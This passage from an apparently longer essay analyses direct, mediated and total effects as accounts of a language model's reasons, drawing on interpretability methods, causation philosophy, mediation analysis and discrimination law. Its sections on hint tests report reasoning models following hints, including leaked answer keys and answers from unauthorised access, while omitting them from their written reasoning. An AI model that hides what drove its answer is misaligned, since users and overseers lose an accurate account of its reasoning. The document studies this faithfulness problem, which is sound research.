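| Method | An effect is direct if it does not pass through | Treatment of the rest of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the chain of thought | the written reasoning | recomputes |
| Patching the final sum (*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*) | any later layer | later layers keep their old outputs |
| Path patching (Wang and colleagues) | another attention head | MLPs recompute |
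| Attribution graph (Ameisen and colleagues) | another feature | attention patterns stay fixed |
| Features at every layer (Kamath and colleagues) | a feature at a layer in between | a separate analysis covers attention |

Path patching and attribution graphs can classify the same computation in opposite ways without either being wrong, so these definitions can't be ranked from loose to strict. In the acronym example, the attribution graph's direct edge from "Digital" to "DAG" has to go through at least one attention head, because only attention can move information from one token to another. Wang and colleagues count an effect that another head passes on as indirect. Conversely, if a head writes something that a later MLP turns into "say DAG", the whole effect is direct under path patching, while an attribution graph shows an intermediate feature.

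Weinberger's point that "direct" is relative to the chosen graph is easy to see in a small example with invented numbers. Suppose a hint raises the logit of B by 5, and a researcher's graph has only two nodes:

hint → B: 5

The whole effect is direct. A colleague now identifies a feature F that the hint activates and that promotes B. The hint raises F by 2, and each unit of F raises the logit by 1.5:

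hint → F → B: 2 × 1.5 = 3

hint → B: 2

The total is still 5 and the model is the same, but three fifths of the effect is now mediated. Adding another feature on the remaining arrow could make the last 2 mediated as well. Even the residual stream, which looks like a natural direct connection, becomes a chain of intermediate steps once a researcher places features on it at every layer, as Kamath and colleagues do. This seems to be a problem for the view that only the direct route reveals a model's reason, since on that view adding enough nodes would leave the model with no reasons at all.

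A defender can reply that a claim about routes is true or false relative to a stated graph. Once the researcher has named F as the mediator and fixed a baseline, an experiment can measure how much the hint changes the logit while F keeps its baseline value. "All 5 is direct" and "only 2 is direct" don't contradict each other, because the first is not about F. I think this reply is right, but it doesn't determine which graph to use, so a view that gives the direct route a special status needs another reason to choose a particular mediator. One possible reason is that the chain of thought is the part people can read.

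Although directness is relative to a graph, a graph can still misdescribe the model. For one prompt about capital cities, Ameisen and colleagues compared their cross-layer transcoder with a set of transcoders that each imitate a single layer. The average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the single-layer graph. On a similar prompt, the single-layer graph showed a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, which the cross-layer graph merged into features at the first layer. Merging these copies is convenient, but Ameisen and colleagues also saw signs that "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features were reinforcing each other along the chain, and the shorter graph hides this.

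*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests this worry on a toy model whose true circuit is known. The transcoder reproduced the model's behaviour but represented its multi-step circuit as a sum of one-step circuits. The penalty on the number of active features can encourage this. The graph then shows a direct effect where the model has an intermediate step, which is a factual error regardless of which nodes the researcher prefers.

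The usual quality scores may not reveal a shortcut that skips a real step. One of them, the replacement score, is the share of influence that runs from the prompt to the output without passing through an error term. On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report 0.61 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for the single-layer ones, and *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) raises the score a little further by letting the number of active features vary between layers. A shortcut leaves no unexplained gap in the graph, so it doesn't lower the score. Interventions on the original model are a better check, particularly ones that block the suspected intermediate step to see whether the output changes.

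## The view that the whole influence counts

Adding a node to a graph can turn a direct effect into a mediated one, but the total effect stays the same. The simplest view of a model's reasons relies on the total effect. It counts an influence as part of the reason for an output if removing the influence would have changed the output, whether the effect was direct or mediated. In the invented professor case, deleting the professor's sentence lowers the probability of B from 0.90 to 0.10. On this view, the sentence is a reason for the answer, and a response that argues for B without mentioning it leaves out a reason, even if most of the influence passed through the written reasoning.

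### Causes as difference-makers

The philosopher David Lewis worked out the best-known version of the idea that a cause makes a difference in 1973. To find out whether one event caused another, we ask whether the second would have happened without the first. Lewis later adapted this definition to chancy events, which include a language model's choice of words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that, in the adapted version, an event depends on a cause if the event would have been much less likely without it. A fall from 0.90 to 0.10 qualifies, and the definition doesn't mention the route by which the cause has its effect.

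Lewis also counted anything at the start of a chain of such dependences as a cause of what comes at the end. On this view, if the hint produced the false claim about the Hohokam and the claim produced the answer, the hint caused the answer. Some philosophers doubt that causation always carries through a chain. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and walks on. The boulder caused him to duck, and ducking let him keep walking, but it sounds wrong to say the boulder caused him to keep walking. The total effect gives a more sensible result here, because he would have kept walking if the boulder had never moved.

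James Woodward, who ties causation to interventions, similarly holds (1997) that a good explanation shows how the outcome would have changed if the conditions had been different. The silent response in the professor case does badly by this standard, because a reader learns that the Hohokam built mounds and grew maize but cannot work out that the model would have answered A without the professor.

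A student who pastes in a question along with a teacher's guess may want to know whether the model would have agreed without the guess. How the guess reached the answer doesn't matter for that purpose. Chua and Evans relate their hint test to experiments in which people read a model's explanation of one answer and then try to predict its answer to another question. Someone who trusted the response that doesn't mention the professor's hint would predict B with or without the hint, and would usually be wrong.

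However, the argument from prediction favours the total effect only when the prompt changes. Suppose the professor's sentence stays in the prompt, but somebody replaces the model's reasoning with the text it would have written without the hint. In the invented case, the probability of B falls to 0.30, which nobody could predict from the total effect of 0.80.

Backup causes are a more serious difficulty, and the biggest one for Lewis's theory. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's throw plainly caused the bottle to break, even though it would have broken without her throw. A prompt can be redundant in the same way. If it includes a professor's opinion and a leaked answer key that both favour B, the model may still answer B when either one is removed. The simple test would then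 imply that neither was a reason.

The usual repair is to hold everything outside the process from Suzy's throw to the shattering as it actually was, and then ask what would have happened without her throw. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw counts as a cause. When two causes act at once, the repair also allows setting one of them to a value it didn't actually have. For example, a researcher could delete the answer key and then check whether the professor makes a difference. But using the repair requires deciding which variables belong to the process and which to hold fixed, so even anyone who holds this view needs some account of routes once there are backups.

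### How a hint test works

Hint tests put the difference-making view into practice. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, sets out the usual procedure:

1. Ask the model a question without a hint, and record its answer and reasoning.
2. Ask the same question with a hint that favours a particular option.
3. Keep the case only if the answer changed, and changed to the hinted option.
4. Have a judge, normally another language model, decide whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

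The faithfulness rate is the number of cases with an acknowledgement divided by the number kept in step 3. If a hint changes 100 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 40 of them, the rate is 40 per cent. The first three steps identify answers that the hint changed, and the fourth counts a case as a failure if the reasoning doesn't acknowledge the hint. No step tests whether the hint influenced the answer through the written reasoning or bypassed it, which takes a separate experiment. A low rate is therefore a sign of unfaithfulness only if the reasoning should acknowledge the hint's whole influence, including any that bypassed the reasoning.

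One changed answer doesn't prove that the hint caused the change. Chua and Evans found that their models switched answers about 1 to 5 per cent of the time because of randomness or small differences in wording, while the hints typically made reasoning models switch 10 to 30 per cent of the time. For a weak hint, a noticeable share of the switches could be accidents that the model had no reason to mention. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using wrong hints on questions that the model answers correctly without them. The questions are also open-ended, so the model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance.

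The measured rate at which models acknowledge a hint also depends on the judge's instructions. Chua and Evans require the response to convey that the model would have chosen differently without the hint, so repeating the professor's opinion isn't enough. Young asks whether the reasoning depends on the hint to reach its answer. A judge who accepts any mention of the hint will report much higher rates.

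### How often models mention the hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. They added features to prompts, such as suggested answers, that changed the models' answers without appearing in the explanations. Early models in such tests, including GPT-3.5, typically wrote a plausible case for the suggested answer instead.

Chua and Evans gave seven kinds of hint to reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length before answering. The table covers four of the seven and gives the percentage of switched answers in which the model acknowledged the hint.

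| Hint | QwQ-32B-Preview | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best model not trained this way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 47 | 68 | 59 | 13 |
| A black square beside the answer, as in earlier examples | 17 | 35 | 25 | 3 |
| A long argument for one option | 16 | 47 | 34 | 2 |
| An answer inserted as if the model had already given it | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

When a user simply objected and asked "Are you sure?", the models that changed their answers almost never gave the objection as the reason. Chua and Evans suggest that training may make some influences more acceptable to mention than others. They also checked whether reasoning models do better only because they write more and so mention everything. Reasoning models still did better than random mentioning would predict, except on the inserted answer and "Are you sure?".

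In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint: an opinion, the model's supposed earlier answer, a visual pattern, an answer key in the question's metadata, leaked grading code and an answer obtained through unauthorised access. According to Young, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

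Young tested 12 open-weight models with a version of the same six hints. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the rate at which models acknowledged them ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of this variation, and the choice of judge explained more. Young scored every case twice, once with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge and once with a procedure that accepted certain key phrases outright and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of models.

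| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Key phrases first |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system's expected answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer from unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint has one of the lowest rates in the first column and the highest in the second, probably because the models nearly always mention the professor but often present the answer as if it rested on other evidence. A defender of the whole-influence view should prefer the first column, because a reader who learns only that the professor favoured B still doesn't know that this opinion changed the answer.

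The same ambiguity may explain an apparent conflict with *Unspoken Hints*, which covers GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash on mathematics and logic problems. Those models tended to acknowledge hints presented as someone's opinion but to use leaked answers without mentioning them. This matches Young's second column better than the first. *Unspoken Hints* also reports that the models often referred to hints given as equations but adopted bare answers without comment.

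Whether a model appears to disclose the hint also depends on whether a judge reads its reasoning or only its final answer. By a rough keyword count, the hint was mentioned in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning from Young's models but in only 28.6 per cent of the final answers shown to the user. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero.

DeepSeek-R1 appears in all three experiments, with rates of 59 per cent for Chua and Evans's professor hint, 39 per cent across Chen and colleagues' six hints and 74.8 per cent across Young's. Young's hints were more explicit, and the model behind the service may have changed. A 2026 repeat of Chen and colleagues' test also found much higher rates for R1 with a recent judge. When Claude 3 Opus, a judge from the period of the original experiment, scored the same transcripts, the result was close to the original figure. A difference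 of 30 points between two published rates may therefore be due more to the judges than to the models.

The 2026 repetition covered thirty models, including recent ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Every model followed some of the hints, so the test still worked, although Anthropic had reported that its newer models hardly used such hints any more. The models followed correct hints more often than wrong ones, yet all thirty acknowledged a hint more often when it was wrong, by a median of about 34 percentage points. The gap was still 21 points when the researchers counted any mention of the hint, and 19 when they left out questions that a model sometimes got right without help.

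Young describes an earlier experiment that found a more extreme version of the same pattern. On 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent. A model that follows a wrong hint often has to override its own reasoning, which is hard to do in writing without saying why. When the hint is correct, the model can find a sound argument for the answer and present only that. Young and *CRoS* both use only wrong hints, so their rates probably overstate how often models acknowledge everyday suggestions, many of which are correct.

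For many newer models, including the GPT and Gemini models in the 2026 repetition and Anthropic's most recent Claude models, outsiders can see only a summary of the chain of thought. A summary that omits the hint may mean that the model didn't mention it or that the summary left it out, so rates based on summaries aren't comparable with those based on full reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, for instance, often followed wrong hints and rarely acknowledged them, but only summaries of their reasoning were available.

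### When two effects cancel

An influence can have large effects along different pathways and still have a total effect of zero, because those effects cancel out. The standard example, which Weinberger takes from a 1976 paper by Hesslow, is the birth-control pill. The pill produces a blood chemical that promotes thrombosis (blood clots), but it also prevents pregnancy, which can itself cause thrombosis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 in every 10,000 women would get thrombosis without the pill. The chemical alone would add 4 cases and the prevented pregnancies alone would remove 4, so the total effect is zero.

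If only the total effect counts, the pill is no part of the reason why anyone in this population gets thrombosis. That is hard to accept when the chemical caused a particular woman's clot. The example also undermines the argument from prediction, because a woman who couldn't become pregnant anyway would get the added risk without the protection. A hint's effects could cancel out in the same way. The professor's opinion might push the model directly towards B, but also lead it to write a careful rebuttal that pushes it back towards A. If the two effects balanced, the answer would stay at A, and step 3 of the hint test would discard the case.

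Ellery Eells and Nancy Cartwright argued over the pill in the 1980s and early 1990s. Both held that a cause raises the probability of its effect once the right background factors are held fixed. They disagreed about whether those factors could include a mediator, such as pregnancy.

Eells denied that the pill was relevant to thrombosis in two ways within any single population. He accepted that the pill affects both pregnancy and the blood chemical, and that these affect thrombosis. If you call a friend, her phone rings and she picks it up. Among cases where the phone is ringing anyway, your call makes no further difference, but calling her does affect whether she picks up. Holding the mediator (the ringing) fixed would hide the influence in question.

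Cartwright thought it was right to hold pregnancy fixed only for women whose pregnancy status the pill had not determined. She argued that averaging these women with the others would hide the pill's true causal role. If chance determines which women belong to which group, no list of their characteristics can separate them, so her method requires facts about what caused what in each individual case. Eells replied with an example in which a faulty device sometimes makes a phone ring at random. If the device happens to go off every time you call, then following Cartwright's rule, we would hold the ringing fixed and conclude that your calls are irrelevant, although calling normally raises the chance of an answer by 0.9.

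Weinberger argues that participants in this debate were wrong to look for the pill's two effects in differences between women. Path-specific effects compare what would happen to the same woman in different circumstances. With pregnancy as the mediator, the invented numbers above give the pill an average natural direct effect of +4 cases per 10,000 women and an average natural indirect effect of −4.

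Eells was right that measuring the total effect doesn't require holding pregnancy fixed. Cartwright was right that the pill can have two effects in one population, which Eells denied, but finding them doesn't require knowing whose pregnancy the pill actually prevented. With a language model, a researcher can run the comparison on a single question. This distinguishes a hint whose effects cancel within each question from one that pushes the answers to some questions towards B and others away from it, even though both hints could have an average effect of zero over a whole test.

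Woodward's theory already allows for this distinction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains, when two routes cancel, X is not a total cause of Y, but it is still a direct cause if changing X while holding everything else fixed would change Y. A defender of the whole-influence view could therefore count an influence as a reason if it makes a difference along any route. This gives the right answer about the pill, but it requires drawing a graph, and the view was originally attractive because it didn't. It also counts more influences as reasons, when the view already seemed to count too many.

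### Why B rather than A?

If making a difference is enough to be a reason, then the electricity supply, the training data and the person who typed the question are all reasons why the model answered B, because there would have been no such answer if any one of them had been missing. Lewis accepted this result for causes. He thought every event has a huge number of them, and that we mention only those that matter to the conversation. Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, gives the example of a forest fire that depended on a dropped cigarette, a drought and the oxygen in the air. The police will probably name the cigarette and a meteorologist the drought, but most philosophers count all three as causes.

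A better reply is that we ask for reasons relative to a contrast. "Why did the model answer B rather than A?" is a narrower question than "Why did it answer B?". The electricity supply doesn't help to answer the narrower question, because the model needed electricity for either answer. The professor's sentence does help, because the model would probably have answered A without that sentence.

The cause may need a contrast as well. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Suzy steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill because she is allergic to coconut. Stealing the cake made her ill if the alternative was leaving the shop with nothing, but not if the alternative was paying for it. Jonathan Schaffer builds both contrasts into causation itself, so that a full causal claim includes a cause, an outcome and an alternative to each. Whether a claim with all four terms is true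 doesn't depend on who is asking.

A hint test specifies all four, because it measures whether including the professor's sentence, rather than leaving it out, led the model to answer B rather than A. This defends the test well against the charge that it treats everything upstream as a reason. But the experimenter chose the contrast, and a model that receives only the hinted prompt cannot know which contrast was chosen. If the experimenter had compared two orderings of the options instead, the complete explanation might have been that B came first.

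Contrasts also don't rule out an influence just because it is trivial. Some of the accidental switches that Chua and Evans measured came from small changes in the prompt. If deleting a comma would have changed the answer from B to A, the comma explains why the model answered B rather than A, just as the professor's sentence does. That is the right result for predicting what the model will do, since anyone relying on the answer would want to know about the comma. But calling the comma the model's reason is much less natural, and a defender who refuses to do so must require more of a reason than that it made a difference.

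## The view that only the direct route counts

A stricter view is that an influence is a reason for an output only to the extent that it acts on the output without going through the mediator. Any effect that goes through the mediator is credited to the mediator. Suppose a friend tells you to check a restaurant bill, and you refuse to pay because you find that the waiter has charged you twice for the wine. You wouldn't have looked without your friend's remark, but it would be odd to give the remark as your reason. It would be your reason if you had taken it to mean that the bill was wrong and refused to pay without looking.

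On this view, the professor's sentence in the invented case gets credit only for its natural direct effect, which is 0.20 of the total 0.80 rise in the probability of B. The written reasoning gets credit for what it added, so the silent response leaves out a much smaller reason than it does on the whole-influence view. There are also fewer reasons to list. The person who typed the question affects the answer only through the prompt, so that person no longer counts as a reason once the prompt is treated as a mediator. The comma still counts, because it may act as directly as the professor's sentence does.

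### The argument from stability

Pearl uses the birth-control pill to argue that direct effects matter scientifically. The pill's direct effect on thrombosis is a biological relationship, which he expects to be the same whether or not a woman is married or likely to conceive. A researcher can therefore apply it from one setting to another. The total effect varies between populations because it also depends on how many pregnancies the pill prevents. In the invented numbers used earlier, the direct effect is four extra cases per 10,000 in both populations, while the total effect is zero in one and four among women who can't conceive.

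A developer might train a model so that hints no longer change its written reasoning, and would want to know how much the hints still influenced its output. Pearl describes a similar problem for a company whose drug causes headaches, which lead some patients to take aspirin. The company wants to remove this side effect and needs to know whether the drug would still work if it no longer affected patients' aspirin use. The average natural direct effect measures how well the drug would work in that case.

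However, the direct effect is stable only if it doesn't depend on the mediator. In the professor case, the direct effect is 0.20 or 0.50 depending on which text the model has written, so anything that changes the model's reasoning can change it too. Mediated routes can also contain stable links. Pregnancy promotes thrombosis for biological reasons, as the pill's chemical does, while the number of pregnancies the pill prevents varies across settings. Stability is a good reason to look for links that hold across settings, but they needn't be on the direct route.

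### Discrimination law

Courts have a practical reason to separate the direct route from the mediated one. An employer might hire fewer women than men because fewer female applicants have a relevant qualification, or because the employer prefers men. According to Pearl, discrimination lawsuits concern only the direct influence of sex or race. US law also allows some claims against neutral requirements that exclude one group more often, but Pearl's description fits cases about why an employer treated a particular person badly.

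The usual test comes from *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel Corporation*, which a US federal appeals court decided in 1996. A white supervisor dismissed Cathy Carson, who was also white, before her probationary period ended, and another white employee replaced her. Carson claimed that she lost her job because of her race. The court held that the replacement's race didn't settle the matter. The central question was whether the employer would have done the same if Carson had been of a different race "and everything else had remained the same". She lost the case because the company said she was a mediocre employee who didn't get on with her co-workers, and she hadn't raised a real dispute about that explanation.

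The court illustrated the test with an imaginary employer who keeps black workers only if they rank in the top quarter of the staff, but keeps any white worker in the top half. This employer dismisses a black worker at the 60th percentile. Had he been white with the same ranking, he would have kept his job, so race affected the decision directly. Hiring another black worker afterwards wouldn't change that. But if supervisors had marked black workers down, holding the ranking fixed would hide that discrimination.

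Pearl presents his natural direct effect as a literal translation of the court's test, but the size of the direct effect depends on the starting point. A court starts from the decision the employer actually made, which corresponds to the hinted run in the professor case. Measured from that run, the direct effect is 0.50, not 0.20.

In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for long-standing employees whose employers had allegedly fired them simply for being homosexual or transgender. The Court used the "but-for" test of causation, in which a judge changes one thing at a time and sees whether the outcome changes. Under this test, an event can have several causes. National Law Review's *‘But-For’ Causation Under Bostock* quotes the Court as saying that employers can't escape liability by naming another factor that contributed. Sex doesn't have to account for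 most of the decision, so the court doesn't need to divide the effect into shares.

The but-for test resembles the whole-influence view because it doesn't mention routes, but applying it requires choosing what to hold fixed. An essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation describes how the justices differed on this choice. The majority described Gerald Bostock as a man attracted to men. If we change his sex and keep the attraction to men, he becomes a woman attracted to men, whom his employer wouldn't have fired for that. Justice Alito, dissenting, treated homosexuality as a characteristic distinct from sex. If we keep that fixed instead, Bostock becomes a woman attracted to women, whom the employer might also have fired. Both comparisons change one thing, and no further fact about the employer shows which is right.

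Nabi and Shpitser (2018), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define discrimination as the effect of a sensitive feature, such as sex or race, along paths that somebody has chosen in advance to disallow. In their example, an applicant's sex might affect a construction firm's decision to hire them as a labourer directly, through the number of children they have, or through a test of physical strength. Nabi and Shpitser disallow the first two paths but allow the path through the strength test, because the job requires strength. For an accounting job, they would disallow that path too.

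One study used the records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, to predict who would reoffend. For illustration, it treated prior convictions as a fair basis for prediction even where race had influenced them. In an ordinary model, changing a defendant's race from white to black while keeping the convictions the same multiplied the predicted odds of reoffending by 1.3. Keeping this ratio between 0.95 and 1.05 lowered accuracy from 67.8 to 66.4 per cent. Someone who thinks that unequal policing produced some of the convictions would also rule out the path through convictions, and could find a different amount of discrimination in the same records.

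This makes the law a weaker precedent for the direct-only view than it first appears. The path through the number of children is mediated, yet Nabi and Shpitser rule it out. They judge a path by whether it is permissible, and directness is only a rough guide to that. A professor's opinion might act along a permissible path if it leads a model to find a sound argument. If it leads the model to invent a fact about the Hohokam, few people would call the path permissible, even though it also runs through the written reasoning.

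### Direct contributions to the output scores

Inside a network, researchers can calculate a direct effect without rerunning the model, because the final residual stream is a sum of the components' outputs. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define a component's direct effect on a token's logit as

DE = w · c

where c is the list of numbers the component wrote at the final position and w is the list of weights the model uses to score that token. The scale of the final normalisation step stays fixed. If a component wrote (2, −1) and the weights for "B" are (0.5, −1), its direct effect is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−1) = 2, so it raised the logit of B by 2. Adding up these contributions gives the whole logit, apart from a constant.

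This measure is exact and takes little compute, but it leaves out almost everything that happens in the early layers. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, researchers changed one word in a small Llama model's instructions so that it answered as, say, a "good student" or a "bad student". They found that the first few MLP layers had a large total effect on the answer, but only MLP layers near the end had any direct effect. The early layers turned the word into a richer representation that later attention layers used.

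The professor's sentence can reach the final position only through attention, so its direct effect by this measure is always zero. Anyone who wants to count hints as reasons therefore needs a coarser graph, such as the one in which the chain of thought is the only mediator.

### The Hydra effect

If a component has a large direct effect on an answer, removing it should make that answer much less likely. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they calculated the direct effect on the logit of the model's most likely next token. They measured the total effect by replacing the layer's output with its output from other prompts.

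McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since removing a layer might also disrupt later layers that relied on it. The total effect was smaller for most prompts and layers. When they removed attention layer 18 in one example, layer 20 began to contribute more to the same logit. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading token's score, also lowered it less after the removal.

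At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two changes restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the direct effect and the compensation explained 92 per cent of the variance. The model compensated even though its developers hadn't used dropout, a training method that switches off parts of a network at random. Some researchers had suspected that models learn to compensate because of dropout.

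Suppose a layer adds 1 to a logit, but the logit falls by only 0.3 when a researcher removes the layer. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the layer that acted in the intact model is responsible, or the ones that compensate. If a backup took over, the direct-only view has the better answer, because the layer did add 1 in the original run and the backup, like Billy's rock, was not needed. The total effect of 0.3 therefore understates what the layer did.

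But the same numbers can arise without any backup. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, an early component adds x to a logit, and a later component subtracts 0.7x in response. When the researcher removes the early component, the later one stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Here the total effect is the better measure, because the early component's net contribution to the output was only 0.3x. Its direct effect overstates its influence by ignoring the cancellation already happening in the intact model.

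### Backups or counterweights?

Rushing and Nanda tested single attention heads in several families of models, using ordinary text instead of a narrow set of factual prompts. They measured self-repair as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the removed head's direct effect

If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from one token to the next and sometimes exceeded the head's direct effect. Part of it came from the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies what is left. By a rough estimate, this amplification alone made up for about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, although no other component had taken over the head's function.

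Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) focus on backups in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. In GPT-2 small, they removed the three name movers that help the model complete the sentence about Mary and John. The margin between the right and wrong names fell by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing both groups did 1.9 times as much damage as the two separate removals added together. Gong and colleagues also prove that testing components one at a time in the intact model can fail to distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant component, because both have a direct effect of zero there.

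Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like repair is mostly opposition that was present all along. They studied four models that judged statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then weakened the signal from these neurons in steps and measured how much later components contributed to the verdict. The contributions roughly followed a straight line:

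E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 when the signal has its normal strength and 0 when it no longer distinguishes true from false. "Own" is the component's contribution when λ is 0, and γ is its response to the signal. If γ is negative, the component is a counterweight, meaning it pushes harder against the verdict as the signal gets stronger. Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads that the experiment could reach also responded linearly, and all seven were counterweights.

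The two accounts may partly describe the same components. If a component's "own" is 1 and its γ is −1, it contributes 0 when the signal is at normal strength and 1 when the signal is gone. It would look like a dormant backup even though it had been responding to the signal throughout. Ahmad and colleagues tested mainly one task and one answer position, so it is too early to say that all backups work this way.

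Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured several kinds of compensation together in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. When they removed ten heads that retrieve the right name in GPT-2 XL, the network made up for 0.97 of the lost logits. Heads that normally suppress the name supplied 0.32 of this by suppressing it less, and the net change in the other components supplied 0.51. Most of the rest came from normalisation.

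Gupta and colleagues then compared models of different sizes after removing enough heads to cut the direct contribution by 0.5 logits. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters restored about 0.55, slightly more than it had lost. The version with 12 billion parameters still lost about 0.38 overall. Equal direct losses therefore led to very different total losses, much as in Pearl's argument from stability. Someone who wants to know how the output will change needs the total loss, which the direct contribution alone doesn't predict.

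### The patient who needs both drugs

Pearl's patient is a harder case for the direct-only view. He takes aspirin only if he gets the drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. Suppose also that aspirin alone does nothing for him. In the table, 1 means that he recovers.

| | No aspirin | Aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| No drug | 0 | 0 |
| Drug | 0 | 1 |

A patient gets the drug, takes the aspirin and recovers. The drug's natural direct effect is zero, so the direct-only view implies that the drug is not part of the reason he recovered, even though he wouldn't have recovered without it. The natural indirect effect, through the aspirin, is also zero, so the recovery is due entirely to the joint effect of the drug and the aspirin.

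A defender can appeal to the controlled direct effect, which finds the drug's contribution in the right-hand column but is zero in the left-hand column, so the defender has to say which aspirin level counts. Under Pearl's general definition, a variable has a controlled direct effect if it makes a difference at some level of the other variables. This would make far too many things reasons. For example, a researcher could give the model a chain of thought that ends with a decision to accept whatever the professor thinks. The professor's sentence would then matter a great deal, even if it had made no difference to the original answer.

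Fixing the mediator at its actual level is more reasonable. The patient did take aspirin, so we leave the aspirin in place, remove the drug and find that he doesn't recover. This is the comparison in *Carson*, and it gives the professor's sentence a direct effect of 0.50.

If the patient recovers only with both the drug and the aspirin, someone who counts only the direct route can no longer divide the credit between the routes. Removing either one prevents the recovery, so each gets credit for all of it. The direct effect also loses the stability that made it attractive, because it now depends on whether patients take aspirin when they have a headache. The drug also led the patient to take the aspirin, and neither the natural nor the controlled direct effect includes that contribution.

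## The view that the intermediate step is the reason

The direct-only view leaves out the effect the drug had by leading Pearl's patient to take aspirin. A third view holds that the reason for an output is the intermediate step, meaning whatever the influence produced and the output then depended on. The influence only explains how that step came about. In the restaurant, the reason is the double charge, and your friend's remark explains why you noticed it. In the professor case, the reason for answering B is the claim about the Hohokam's temple mounds, and the professor's sentence explains why the model wrote that claim.

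Since the model has already answered B, the relevant number is the necessary indirect effect, which is 0.60 of the total 0.80. The other 0.20 bypassed the text but must have passed through something inside the network, and a defender of this view would look there for the rest of the reason. Adding nodes to the graph, a problem for the direct-only view, only gives this view more intermediate steps that could be part of the reason.

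### Screening off

Suppose smoke sets off an alarm, and the alarm wakes a sleeper. Once we know that the alarm rang, it makes no difference to the chance of waking whether the smoke came from a fire or from burnt toast. Philosophers, following Hans Reichenbach's work of the 1950s, say that the alarm screens off the smoke from the waking. In symbols, M screens off X from Y if

P(Y | M, X) = P(Y | M)

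The argument for the intermediate step is that once an explanation includes M, adding X gives no further information about Y.

This condition fails in the invented professor case. After the hinted text, the probability of B is 0.40 without the professor's sentence and 0.90 with it, so the prompt still says much about the answer to someone who has read the text. The text would screen off the hint if the probability of B were 0.90 after the hinted text and 0.10 after the unhinted text with either prompt. The argument therefore covers only cases in which the whole influence passes through the mediator.

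The argument from screening off also applies too widely. The signal in the sleeper's auditory nerve screens off the alarm. In a transformer, the final state of the residual stream fixes the score of every possible next token, so it screens off everything else, including the written reasoning. If screening off were enough to make something the reason, every output would have the same kind of reason, a long list of numbers just before the end.

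### Proportionality

An example from Stephen Yablo's *Mental Causation* (1992) suggests where to stop. A pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet was enough to make her peck, but she would have pecked at a crimson one too, so Yablo concludes that the cause was its being red. A cause should be proportional to its effect, including what the effect required and leaving out detail that made no difference.

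The last state of the residual stream is too specific, like scarlet, because many slightly different lists of numbers would also have produced B. The professor's sentence may be too specific as well. If a leaked answer key or a blog post would also have led the model to B through the same claim about the Hohokam, then that claim is what these cases have in common.

The comparison is imperfect because red and scarlet are the same colour described in more or less detail, whereas the professor's sentence is separate from the claim and comes before it. Taken strictly, proportionality might only replace "a Stanford professor favours B" with "some authority favours B", which is still at the start of the chain. To establish that the claim is the reason, a defender has to show by experiment that quite different influences lead to the claim and that changing it changes the answer.

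### Dallas, Texas and Austin

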